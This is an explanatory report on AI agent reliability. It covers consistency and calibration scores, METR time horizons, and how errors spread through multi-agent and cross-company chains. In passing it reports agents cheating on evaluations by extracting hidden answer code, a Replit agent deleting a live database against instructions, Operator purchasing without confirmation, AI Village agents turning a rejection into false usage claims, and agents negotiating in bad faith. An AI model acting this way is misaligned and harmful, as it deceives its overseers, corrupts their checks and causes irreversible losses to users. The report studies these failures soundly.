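Discrimination improved on τ-bench but stagnated or got worse on GAIA. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which publishes the scores, gives the most accurate of the 15 agents 0.54 for discrimination, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. That agent completed 80% of its tasks, but its confidence barely indicated which ones.

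Outcome consistency ranged from 0.55 to 0.87 across the 15 agents, which Rabanser and colleagues describe as low. An agent can get a high score by failing consistently. The least accurate agent completed only 16.7% of tasks and still scored 0.80. Running each task only five times also overstates the consistency of an inconsistent agent, because some tasks will have the same outcome all five times by luck. The erratic agent in the example above, whose true consistency is 0.36, would score about 0.49 on average in a five-run test.

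Even so, the best real agents are much closer to the steady agent than to the erratic one. GPT-5.5 completed 79.5% of the τ-bench tasks, almost exactly the average in the example, with an outcome consistency of 0.83. With five attempts per task, that score means that roughly five to seven of the 26 tasks had mixed results, and the agent always succeeded or always failed at the others. It was less consistent on GAIA, where its overall consistency score, which also covers actions and resources, was 0.61, compared with 0.84 on τ-bench, according to Princeton University's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5.

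The February version of the study understated how consistent agents were because its formula mistakenly gave every task with mixed results a score of zero. Four successes out of five counted the same as an even split. Several readers noticed the mistake, and the final version uses the formula given above. The researchers also found that agents could get GAIA's answers from a file that came with the task or from websites that host copies of the benchmark. They blocked access to both for the final version. The main finding was the same after both corrections.

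Whether the gains are "small" also depends on how one reads the scale. The tracker's overall reliability scores run from 0.69 to 0.87, so the least reliable agent falls short of a perfect score by 0.31 and the most reliable by 0.13, a substantial difference. Accuracy varied far more, from 16.7% to 80%, but accuracy and reliability are measured in different units, so the two trends can only be compared roughly.

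Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. The two benchmarks cover a narrow range of what agents do, and each model ran with only one set of supporting software per benchmark. A language model judged the safety violations and may itself be unreliable. Setting randomness to zero may have made agents look more consistent than they are in normal use. The choice of measures is also partly subjective, since consistency isn't always desirable. An agent that helps people brainstorm, for example, shouldn't produce the same ideas every time.

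### Would a capable enough agent be reliable anyway?

One objection is that reliability needs no separate attention, because an agent that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent and can truthfully report complete confidence every time.

Rabanser and colleagues accept this for a perfect agent but consider it irrelevant in practice, because current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks and researchers keep designing harder ones. Two imperfect agents with the same accuracy can fail in different ways, as the steady and erratic agents do. An agent can also score well on a benchmark and then do badly when users phrase their requests differently.

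But the objection has some force even for imperfect agents. For an agent with an average success rate of a, outcome consistency can't fall below (2a − 1)². That minimum is 0.36 at 80%, 0.81 at 95%, and 0.96 at 99%. So a company whose agent succeeds 99% of the time at a narrow, repetitive job doesn't need to worry much about consistency on that job. It would still need to check the other three dimensions, since a high success rate in testing doesn't show how the agent responds to unfamiliar wording or how bad its failures are.

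Capability and reliability may also be harder to separate than the Princeton results suggest. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a 2025 paper from the evaluation nonprofit METR, attributes much of the growth in what agents can do to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. An agent that notices its own errors will finish more long tasks, and so will score higher on benchmarks meant to measure capability.

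### Task lengths at 50% and 80% success

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures an agent's time horizon. METR first times skilled people on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then runs each agent six times on every task and fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the time a person needs. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts that the agent will succeed half the time. It measures how hard a task is for a person, not how long the agent can work alone.

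The horizon is much shorter if the agent has to succeed more often. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to METR figures posted on the forum LessWrong in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). Raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% cut the task length by more than four fifths.

Many business processes need a success rate far above 80%, but METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, including very short ones, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, which would mean they are also growing, but from a much lower level.

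METR also reports that on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its outcome consistency on these tasks was therefore at least two thirds, which fits the Princeton account of agents as mostly consistent but erratic on a sizeable minority of tasks.

It is less clear whether dependable performance is keeping up with occasional success. METR describes the trends at 50% and 80% success rates as very similar. But a reader in the LessWrong discussion *metr time horizons now 10x year* was puzzled that the two had diverged in early 2026 after moving together for years. A widening gap would mean that agents can sometimes complete much longer tasks without becoming dependable at them.

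### Later models

Agents have improved a lot since the newest models in the Princeton study, and METR's original tasks are now too easy to measure them. Even with its 2026 task set, METR considers measurements of time horizons above 16 hours unreliable.

Cheating is another obstacle. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, its estimate of the model's time horizon depended heavily on how it treated attempts to exploit the test. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. A company that judges its agent by an automatic check could have the same problem, because the agent might satisfy the check without doing the work.

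Anthropic's strongest models are very capable but still make ordinary mistakes. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model METR had previously tried could solve. But it occasionally misread nuanced instructions, and it chose poor measures of success on an open-ended research task. In November, METR (2026) reported that Claude Mythos 5.2, the successor to Mythos 5, was substantially better than Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results a program can check.

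Later that month METR updated its measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), using longer and more open-ended tasks to test abilities relevant to AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially but that models remain weaker at judgement than at coding. For instance, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Many office tasks are more like designing tests than like coding, because no program can check whether a briefing or a negotiating position is good.

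Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested models on its own office work. In the first round, in October, it gave six models 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff judged the results by the standard they apply to human work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%.

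Newer models were tested in November, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six met Epoch's standard for an employee. Two of them, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, had the highest scores on Epoch's index of benchmark results, so the top benchmark scores did not guarantee work that Epoch would accept from its staff.

The Epoch test measures the quality of the work rather than its consistency, and it covers only one small organisation's tasks. Work that falls short of Epoch's standard can still be useful, since an employee may be able to correct a draft faster than write one, but someone has to make those corrections. The Princeton tracker has no scores yet for the models in Epoch's test, so it is unknown whether their consistency and discrimination have improved as much as their capability.

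### When nobody checks the result

How reliable an agent needs to be depends on whether a person reviews its output before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues distinguish agents that assist a person in this way from agents whose output is the final action. They argue that coding assistants spread widely despite imperfect reliability because programmers could reject bad suggestions. In their view, an agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be a useful assistant but is not acceptable as an unattended system.

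Suppose the retailer's purchasing agent drafts 100 orders a week and gets ten wrong. If an employee reviews every order and catches nine of the mistakes, one wrong order goes out. The agent would need a success rate of 99%, rather than 90%, to do as well without the reviewer. Even then, if its errors were independent, only about 37% of weeks would pass without a wrong order. In a chain of agents, a supplier's agent may act on a mistake before anyone notices it.

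The severity of errors matters as much as their number. A wrong delivery note takes a minute to fix, while an order for 1,000 kettles instead of 100 may be impossible to cancel. Rabanser and colleagues cite an agent from the software company Replit that deleted a live database after being told not to, and OpenAI's Operator, which made a purchase without asking for the required confirmation. They argue that their measures could have exposed both weaknesses before release. This is plausible, but they matched the failures to the measures afterwards and did not test either product.

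Reviewing everything is expensive, and it works only if reviewers have time to look properly. A company could instead let the agent act alone when its confidence is high and send the other cases to an employee. This works only if the agent's confidence reliably separates its successes from its failures, and most agents' confidence doesn't. On τ-bench, Rabanser and colleagues found that for most models, setting aside low-confidence cases worked no better than setting aside random ones. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. Sorting by type of task is more promising if the agent resembles the steady agent, but the company has to run each type many times to learn which types it can trust the agent to handle.

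Rabanser and colleagues recommend that organisations set minimum scores for consistency and safety before an agent moves from a trial into real use. With the agent-building tools described earlier, a builder can let an agent run unattended simply by turning off its approval requests. An error rate that was tolerable while someone approved each email then applies to every email the agent sends.

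## What happens to an error as it passes from agent to agent?

An error at the start of a chain does most of its damage when later agents accept it and act on it, which is called error propagation. If the retailer's stock agent asks for 1,000 kettles instead of 100, the purchasing agent might notice that the retailer has never ordered more than 200. If it doesn't, the supplier's sales agent receives an order that looks normal, and the carrier's freight agent books ten times the space needed.

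### The simplest model

Suppose n agents work in sequence and each gets its step right with probability p. If their errors are independent and no agent corrects another's, the chain succeeds with probability p^n.

The kettle order has five agents. If each is right 95% of the time, the order succeeds 77% of the time. At 99% each, it succeeds 95% of the time. For the order to succeed 99% of the time, each agent would have to be right about 99.8% of the time.

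The arithmetic is correct, but it rests on doubtful assumptions, one of which is that every error ruins the order. If the freight agent misspells the warehouse manager's name, the kettles still arrive. So p should be the share of steps without a damaging error, which may be higher than an agent's success rate on a strict test.

The model also assumes that nobody corrects anything. A slightly longer formula allows for correction:

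q(next) = (1 − r) · q + h · (1 − q)

Here q is the probability that the work is wrong when it reaches an agent, and q(next) is the probability that it is wrong when it leaves. The agent repairs wrong work with probability r and introduces an error into correct work with probability h. If h is 5% and r is zero, five agents succeed 77% of the time, as before. They succeed 81% of the time if each agent repairs 10% of the errors it receives, and 91% if each repairs half.

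Repair matters even more in long chains, where the success rate would otherwise fall towards zero as the chain grows. When agents repair errors, the share of wrong orders levels off at h/(h + r), which is one in three if they repair 10% of errors and one in eleven if they repair half.

The remaining assumption is that the agents fail independently. If their errors are correlated, meaning that different agents tend to make them together, the chain can fail less often, but its failures can be harder to catch. Suppose all five agents run on the same model, which misreads the same 5% of orders. Their failures then overlap completely, and the chain succeeds 95% of the time rather than 77%. But no agent can repair another's mistake, because each would misread the order in the same way.

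### How often later agents correct an error

Barrak (2025), in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, measured repair and harm in a chain of three agents that answered multiple-choice questions. A planner proposed an answer. An executor saw the question and the planner's answer, then gave its own. A critic saw the question and both answers, then gave the final answer. Barrak filled the roles with GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro in eight combinations. The 673 questions covered programming, logic and standardised exams.

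Most of the final errors started with the planner. According to Barrak, later agents had repair rates of 1.3% to 10.0%, depending on the model and role, and harm rates of 0.25% to 1.9%. Both rates appear to be shares of all questions, including those that the previous agent had already answered correctly. The repair rates therefore probably understate how often later agents correct the errors they receive, and neither rate can be used as r or h in the formula above.

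Barrak's accuracy figures suggest that repair was more common. GPT-4o was the planner in two of the combinations:

| Questions | GPT-4o's first answers that were wrong | Final answers wrong with GPT-4o in all three roles | Final answers wrong with Claude as executor and Gemini as critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standardised exams | 40.5% | 22.8% | 9.1% |
| Programming | 11.0% | 11.0% | 0.8% |
| Logic | 28.6% | 28.6% | 19.4% |

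On the programming and logic questions, GPT-4o made no net improvement to its own planner's answers, while Claude and Gemini together removed many of the errors. This fits the idea that a model tends to accept mistakes it would make itself. But Gemini was also much more accurate than GPT-4o when each worked alone, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of using a different model from the benefit of using a better one. GPT-4o did correct many of its own planner's errors on the exam questions.

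These conditions made errors easier to repair, because every agent saw the original question and each question had one right answer. In the kettle order, the customs broker's agent sees only the shipment details, so it has nothing to compare the quantity with. The models tested are also old now, and newer ones may be better at spotting errors in what they receive.

### Mistakes that models share

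A retailer worried that its agents will miss the same errors might buy its checking agent from a different supplier. This helps to the extent that different models make different mistakes.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. They used answers from two public leaderboards. On HELM, which had 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models agreed 60% of the time on average when both were wrong, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, which had 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

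The 60% figure measures how often two models were wrong in the same way on questions that both got wrong, not how often one model is wrong when another is.

Models from the same company shared a larger proportion of their errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Progress may therefore not solve the problem, because better models make fewer errors but have more of the remaining ones in common.

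Some of the agreement may have benign causes. The chance levels assume that models are equally likely to pick any wrong option, but test-writers often include one that misleads people too. If a leaderboard's official answer is wrong, two good models that both give the right answer will be counted as making the same error. That could explain part of the link between accuracy and agreement.

Kim and colleagues also used some models to mark the answers of others. Each marker overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted any wrong answer it would have given too. The effect was larger for some models from the marker's own company. A checking agent would have the same weakness if it judged another agent's work only against its own model's answers.

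Having many models vote doesn't remove the problem either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a 2026 benchmark of legal questions, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but that answer often lost the vote. A user who didn't know which model was best might still prefer the vote to picking a model at random.

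Correlated errors can affect several organisations even if their agents never exchange a message. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% would get no interview. When each firm instead used a randomly chosen language model, around 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been poorly suited to the job, so the figure doesn't measure errors alone. But when one model wrongly rejects an applicant, applying to other firms helps less than it would if the models' errors were independent.

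### Why agents accept wrong inputs

Agents usually exchange fluent text, in which an invented figure looks the same as one from a database. Summaries add to the problem. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes agents that condense their records whenever these grow too long. After several rounds, a conclusion may survive without the doubts the agent originally attached to it, and the next agent to read the summary then treats the conclusion as settled.

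Later agents also often act without going back to the evidence or the original task. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, a 2026 comparison of ways to organise agents, describes agents that worked in sequence to estimate a probability. The later ones committed to a confident estimate without checking that the earlier ones had found any real evidence.

When several agents discuss a question, they can accept an answer because others agree with it rather than because evidence supports it. In one group from the same comparison, agents critiqued one another's views and abandoned a correct minority view. Kozobarich describes another experiment, in which agents heard others argue for a false claim with persuasive but false evidence and later recalled the claim as true.

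Agreement among agents is good evidence only if they reached their views independently. Kozobarich cites a case in which two agents rightly rejected a suspicious request, but both relied on the same possibly compromised sign of identity. They then treated their agreement as a second confirmation. In the kettle order, the purchase order, freight booking and customs papers could all give the quantity as 1,000. They would seem to confirm one another, although every figure came from the stock agent's mistake.

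The best-known classification of such failures comes from Cemri, Pan and colleagues' *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025). It covers 1,642 records of runs from seven agent frameworks, which are software kits for building groups of agents, according to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026). It sorts failures into 14 types in three categories, which *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) defines as follows:

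- System design issues include agents that depart from their task or role and systems with no clear condition for stopping.
- Inter-agent misalignment covers breakdowns in coordination, such as a conversation that restarts, a discussion that drifts away from the task, or an agent that ignores what another has told it.
- Task verification covers missing or incorrect checks of intermediate and final results.

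Error propagation mostly involves the last category, since a proper check would have stopped the error. But agents can also accept too little of what other agents tell them, as in the second category. If the purchasing agent ignored the sales agent's message that kettles were out of stock, it would cause a different failure. The classification describes how systems fail but doesn't give the probability that an error will get past the next agent.

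### The contact list that never existed

An incident in the AI Village shows several of these mechanisms together. AI Digest, a project that tracks what AI can do, runs the Village as a public experiment. Agents based on different companies' models work towards a common goal. Each has its own computer and memory file, and they talk in a group chat that visitors can join. In May and June 2025, the goal was to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person.

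AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap* describes how OpenAI's o3 invented a mailing list of 93 people and told Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 to look it up. Sonnet took this as an instruction to create a file, and made an empty one with a matching name. All four agents then spent two hours a day for four days trying to recover the list. They kept searching even though several people told them it had never existed. Claude Opus 4 eventually tried to rebuild the list from its mailbox, and ended up with the addresses of the agents and the project's help desk.

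AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person* reproduces a message in which one of the organisers finally explained to the agents that one of them had probably invented the information and then all of them had recorded it in their memories. Each agent read its memory at the start of a session, so every day it treated the error as something it had already established. The empty file would also have looked like evidence that the list had once existed. The error spread to all four agents even though they used models from three companies.

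That error stayed mostly inside the group, but Kozobarich, an outside observer of the Village, describes a later one that reached other organisations. The agents had built a tool that helps people check which benefits they can claim, and offered it to charities. Heifer International, an anti-poverty charity, sent a polite and probably automated rejection. The agents recorded this as "social proof" that the tool was useful. By the end of the campaign, they were telling other prospects that Heifer's teams used it to check the eligibility of more than 100 million people.

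These incidents show that an invention can survive for days and grow as agents repeat it, but they don't show how often this happens. The Village is not a controlled experiment, and nobody counted the inventions that agents caught immediately. Kozobarich also notes that the agents usually accept human corrections. Problems arose when a correction contradicted what several agents had already written down.

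### When several agents do better or worse than one

One way to prevent agents from spreading errors to one another is to use only one agent. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with groups of agents in 260 configurations, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks. Every configuration had the same tools and about the same total amount of computing, so an agent in a group had less computing available than an agent working alone.

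The study tested a single agent and four kinds of group. In independent groups, agents worked separately and software joined their outputs without comparing them. In centralised groups, a lead agent divided the work and cross-checked the results. In decentralised groups, agents debated with one another. Hybrid groups had both a lead agent and some direct discussion.

On average, groups did 0.3% worse than a single agent, but the results varied widely between tasks. Centralised groups did 80.8% better at financial analysis, averaging 0.631 against 0.349 for a single agent. One agent could study a company's official filings while another read the news and a third assessed its operations. Independent agents did 70% worse at a planning task in the game Minecraft, scoring 0.170 against 0.568, and all the other groups did at least 39% worse. To build a wall, for example, a single agent looked up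 the recipe, placed the materials and crafted the item. A group divided these few steps into separate jobs and used up its budget on messages.

An order that passes through several companies looks more like the planning task, because each step depends on the one before. The comparison is limited, though, because the Minecraft groups split work that one agent could have done alone. The companies don't have that option, since the retailer's agent has no access to the carrier's schedule or the broker's filing system.

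The study also estimates how much groups of agents amplify errors, using two measures that have similar names but give very different results. Task-level amplification is a group's failure rate divided by a single agent's failure rate. Trace-level amplification estimates how much extra computing work coordination failures cause, based on the amount of text in each run's records. The table below gives the published success rates and trace-level figures, along with the failure ratios that those success rates imply.

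| Arrangement | Average success rate | Trace-level amplification | Failure rate relative to a single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 17.2 | 1.18 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 7.8 | 0.98 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 5.1 | 1.03 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 4.4 | 1.01 |

The 17.2 figure can't mean that independent agents failed at 17.2 times as many tasks as a single agent, because a single agent already failed at 53% of them, and failing at every task would give a ratio of only 1.9. Kim, Gu and colleagues put the ratio of task failures at about 1.1 to 1.3, and their average success rates imply slightly less, from 0.98 to 1.18. On those success rates, only the independent groups, whose agents didn't check one another's work, failed clearly more often than a single agent. Decentralised groups, which also had no lead agent but whose agents challenged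 one another in debate, failed about as often as a single agent.

Even as a measure of extra work, 17.2 is hard to interpret. The study reports no coordination failures among independent agents, because they never coordinate, and puts their total extra computing at 58%. The trace-level figure also had no significant effect on success by itself once the analysis controlled for other features of each group. Independent agents don't read each other's output, so they don't form a chain. The figure is therefore a poor guide to what would happen to the kettle order.

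Kim, Gu and colleagues also looked at types of error. They found that a lead agent reduced contradictions and, especially, omissions of information that had come up earlier. But hybrid groups made more numerical errors than a single agent because rounding mistakes passed from one agent to another.

### Error adoption as a contagion

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, treat a false claim like an infection that can pass from an agent to anyone who reads its output. An agent "adopts" the claim if its own output states it or depends on it. If the agent mentions the claim only to reject it, that doesn't count. The model gives the probability s that agent i has adopted the claim after each round of messages:

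s_i(t+1) = (1 − δ) · s_i(t) + (1 − s_i(t)) · [1 − Π(1 − β · s_j(t))]

The first part is the probability that an agent has already adopted the claim and keeps it. In each round, the agent drops the claim with probability δ, perhaps because it finds a contradiction. The second part covers an agent that has not adopted the claim. Each agent it reads that has adopted the claim persuades it with probability β, and the product Π runs over all the agents it reads.

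In this model, an agent is much more likely to accept an error if it comes from several sources. When β is 0.37, one infected source persuades an agent 37% of the time, and three do so 75% of the time. The formula treats the three as separate attempts to persuade, even if all of them are repeating one original mistake.

When few agents have adopted the claim, it tends to spread if β · ρ is greater than δ. The spectral radius of the network, ρ, reflects how strongly messages can circulate among the agents and reinforce one another. In a group of five agents that all read one another, ρ is 4. Xie and colleagues estimated β at 0.37 and δ at 0.025 for groups in which agents talk freely, so β · ρ for such a group of five would be 1.48, far above δ.

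The threshold is less useful for a one-way chain like the kettle order. Nothing returns to an earlier agent, so ρ is zero and the formula never predicts growth, but an error can still reach the last agent. For layered systems, in which work passes from stage to stage, Xie and colleagues estimated β at 0.92. If each agent read the previous one's message once, an error by the first of five agents would have a 72% chance (0.92^4) of reaching the last.

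To test their model, Xie and colleagues planted a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source in six popular agent frameworks. In five of the six, every agent eventually adopted the error, even in some systems with a reviewing agent. The error moved step by step through chains of agents and spread almost at once in groups where every agent read everything.

How far an error spread also depended on where it started. In two frameworks with a manager agent and several workers, an error planted in the manager infected every agent. When it started with a worker, the infection rate was 9.7% in one framework and 15.9% in the other. These rates were lower because the other workers saw the error only if the manager passed it on.

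The 100% adoption rate is alarming, but the test made adoption easy because the notice was in the first agent's system-level instructions, which developers write and agents are supposed to follow. In a separate test, Xie and colleagues inserted false claims as ordinary messages, with nothing to make them look authoritative. These claims spoiled the final result in fewer than 12% of runs in almost every combination of framework and task. An error's chance of spreading seems to depend heavily on how official it looks, and a purchase order passed along a chain of companies may look very official.

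Xie and colleagues also argue that errors become harder to correct over time. They measured the rounds of contaminated work that had built up before someone intervened, and found 1.0 when the correction came at the second step, 2.9 at the fourth and 3.9 at the sixth. A later correction therefore leaves more work to repair, which is almost true by definition. These results don't show that agents resist later corrections more strongly, although the Village agents' search for their list suggests that they sometimes do.

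### Predicting the spread from single agents

The contagion model uses the same β and δ for every agent in a system, but one agent may repeat everything it reads while another checks it. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, measure each agent's response separately and combine the measurements. They call the method REPA, and it works in four steps:

1. The researchers run a group of agents twice on the same question, once normally and once with an error inserted.
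2. A separate language model compares the two runs. It scores how far each agent's input and output changed, from 0 to 1, in four categories: factual errors, invented content, departures from the source and irrelevant content.
3. From many such pairs, the researchers estimate how changes in the messages an agent receives alter its input, and how changes in its input alter its output.
4. They multiply these responses along each path through the group and add the results where paths meet.

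Suppose there is only one category of error, and three agents in a row pass on 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 of any change they receive. The final output would then show 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.36 of the original change. If a second path carried another 0.20 to the same output, the total would be 0.56. REPA estimates how much of an existing error reaches the output, whereas p^n is the probability that no agent makes an error.

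Yu and colleagues tested the method, REPA, on six arrangements of agents and three of Alibaba's Qwen models, using questions that require facts from several documents. They compared the predicted and measured effects of errors using a rank correlation, which is 1 if both put the cases in the same order. REPA averaged 0.84, compared with 0.47 for a direct regression that predicts the final effect from the inserted error without using data on the agents in between. So knowing how each agent responds helps a lot in predicting which systems are most sensitive to errors.

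REPA was only slightly better than the direct regression at predicting how large the effects would be, with an average error of about 0.23 against 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale. The rank correlation also varied by subject, from 0.50 to 0.93 in an extended test of ten sets of questions on topics from the Roman Empire to machine learning.

The predicted scores measure changes in text, so a score of 0.36 doesn't mean a 36% chance of failure. They also depend on which model does the scoring. Yu and colleagues checked their chosen scorer against two stronger models and found good agreement on factual errors but weaker agreement on invented content. The main prediction results came from an earlier scoring procedure, which this check did not cover.

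The experiments also measured how errors affected accuracy. When every agent that read the shared input received the same factual error, average accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model. When only one agent received it, accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 points. The largest of the three models had the highest accuracy without errors, but still lost 21 to 33 points when the error was in the shared input.

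Yu and colleagues found that an error in one place had a small effect, while Xie and colleagues found near-total spread, but the two studies measured different things. Xie and colleagues counted agents that adopted a claim from an official-looking instruction. Yu and colleagues counted wrong answers to questions for which other agents still had the correct evidence. An error is more likely to spread if the other agents have no separate source of information. In the kettle order, only the retailer has the stock count, so every later agent depends on what the purchasing agent passes on.

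The difference between shared and local errors may also matter for connected organisations. If the supplier, the carrier and the broker all look up a product code in the same faulty public database, they receive the same error at once, and their agents may agree on the wrong product.

### From one party's system to several organisations

Nearly all of this evidence comes from systems in which one party controlled every agent. Barrak, Xie and Yu and their colleagues could insert errors, read every message and replace any model. The Village agents used models from different companies, but AI Digest ran them all and could see their records. No study here measured how errors spread through a chain of separately owned agents in ordinary business use.

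Cemri and colleagues' classification has the same limit. As *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out, it comes from systems that share a workspace and a common coordinator. Some of its failure types, such as losing a shared conversation history, don't arise when each agent keeps its own records, but other failures become possible, such as an agent never discovering that another has an ability it needs. The newer classification also includes agents that notice a problem but do nothing about it, and agents that act on confirmation nobody has checked.

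According to Reid and colleagues, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which is backed by more than 30 countries, finds that interactions between agents introduce further risks. Evidence from deployed systems remains limited, and it is hard to say whether errors are more or less likely to spread when different organisations own the agents. A broker that never sees the original order can't correct a wrong quantity. But a supplier has its own reasons to question an order for 1,000 kettles from a customer that usually buys 100, especially if the supplier ships before it gets paid.

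The retailer could find out how often the supplier's agent catches such mistakes by sending it deliberately wrong orders. The retailer would need the supplier's consent to do this safely. It would also need the supplier's logs to tell whether the agent caught a mistake or an ordinary stock limit blocked the order.

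## What else goes wrong when agents work across organisations?

The errors described so far began with one agent's mistake. Agents from different organisations can also fail when each does exactly what its own organisation expects, because nobody has made sure that the organisations expect the same thing.

### One field with two meanings

Suppose the retailer and the supplier have agreed on a structured handoff, so the order travels in fixed, named fields that software can check. The "deadline" field contains 14 March. The retailer's agent reads this as the day the kettles must reach the warehouse, while the supplier's agent reads it as the day they must leave the factory. The supplier ships the kettles on 14 March, and they arrive by sea three weeks later, after the retailer's spring promotion has started.

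Software on both sides checked the field and found a valid date. The retailer's log shows an order with a 14 March deadline, and the supplier's log shows that it met a 14 March deadline. Reid and colleagues call this a silent failure because each agent acts on its own interpretation and neither has an error to report. When the stock agent requested 1,000 kettles instead of 100, the retailer could find the mistake by checking the shelf. Here both records are accurate, so the two companies can only argue about whose definition should apply.

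A misunderstanding over "authorised" could cost more. The purchasing agent might mark an order as authorised once a manager has approved a budget, to show that negotiations can begin. If the supplier's agent takes the word to mean that the retailer has committed to pay, the factory may start production.

Current protocols do little to prevent this. *Beyond Message Passing* (Yuan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) compares 18 of them, including MCP and A2A, across three layers of communication. The communication layer delivers a message intact, the syntactic layer gives it a structure that both sides can parse, and the semantic layer establishes that both sides understand it the same way. Most of the protocols support the first two layers well but offer little for the third.

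Even when a message is well formed, the receiving agent's model has to work out what the sender meant. Yuan and colleagues give the example of a request to book a flight to Springfield. A human travel agent would ask whether the customer meant Illinois or Massachusetts, but the protocols have no built-in step for such a question. *A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2025) makes a similar point with a booking for New York.

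An agent built on a language model can ask a question even when no protocol requires it, and A2A lets a task pause while the agent waits for the answer. That probably helps with "Springfield", since the agent is likely to recognise that several places have that name. It helps much less with "deadline", because the word seems clear to both agents and neither has a reason to ask.

Earlier designers tried to settle meanings in advance through agent languages such as KQML and FIPA-ACL, developed in the 1990s and early 2000s. These relied on handwritten formal vocabularies, which Yuan and colleagues consider too rigid for open-ended settings. A FIPA-ACL message could name its vocabulary, but *A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents* points out that the name was only a label. If two agents didn't already share the vocabulary, the language gave them no way to reconcile their versions.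 Today's protocols are lighter and easier to adopt, but developers have to handle meaning themselves, in prompts and connecting code that someone then has to maintain.

Losses from semantic divergence are hard to count because a silent failure may look like an ordinary late delivery. The problem is real, though, since Eon's engineers had to allow for different meanings of "active customer" even within one company. According to Reid and colleagues, the software-security organisation OWASP has identified semantic divergence as a weakness that a hostile agent could exploit.

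### Authority that changes during a negotiation

An agent can also act on permission that its principal has since withdrawn. Reid and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical purchase of server hardware. A company authorises its purchasing agent to spend up to $20,000 and sends it to an online marketplace to negotiate with sellers' agents. Maintenance problems stretch the talks over several days. During that time, a manager realises that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it in the company's access-management system, which records who is allowed to do what. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it agrees to a price above $10,000.

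The table below adds dates and a price of $15,000 to the example.

| Day | Limit in the company's system | Limit the agent works to | What the seller's side can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: talks begin | $20,000 | $20,000 | A buyer's agent that is ready to negotiate |
| 3: the manager corrects the limit | $10,000 | $20,000 | No change |
| 4: the agents agree on $15,000 | $10,000 | $20,000 | A completed sale |

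Programmers have long known this kind of bug, in which software checks a condition and acts on it after the condition has changed. The gap between the check and the action is often a fraction of a second, but it can last for days in a negotiation between agents.

If the purchase had stayed within one company, the manager could have cancelled it. Here the seller may already have shipped the servers, set aside stock it could have sold to someone else, or hired subcontractors. Reid and colleagues call this cross-boundary irreversibility. The buyer can't undo the deal alone and needs the seller's cooperation, a dispute process or the courts, all of which work at human speed. In the example, the practical remedy is the marketplace's dispute process, where the seller could argue that it had no way of knowing about the new limit.

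A conventional purchasing program could make the same mistake, since the example doesn't depend on a language model. Agents increase the risk because companies can give them longer and less predictable negotiations. When both sides are fully automated, the deal may also close before a person can intervene.

The risk is greater still if the other agent negotiates in bad faith, as agents did in trading simulations cited by Reid and colleagues. An agent might claim to have finished a job that it had not, or honour a series of small deals and then break a large one. Its principal may have promised fair dealing and not know that the agent is doing this.

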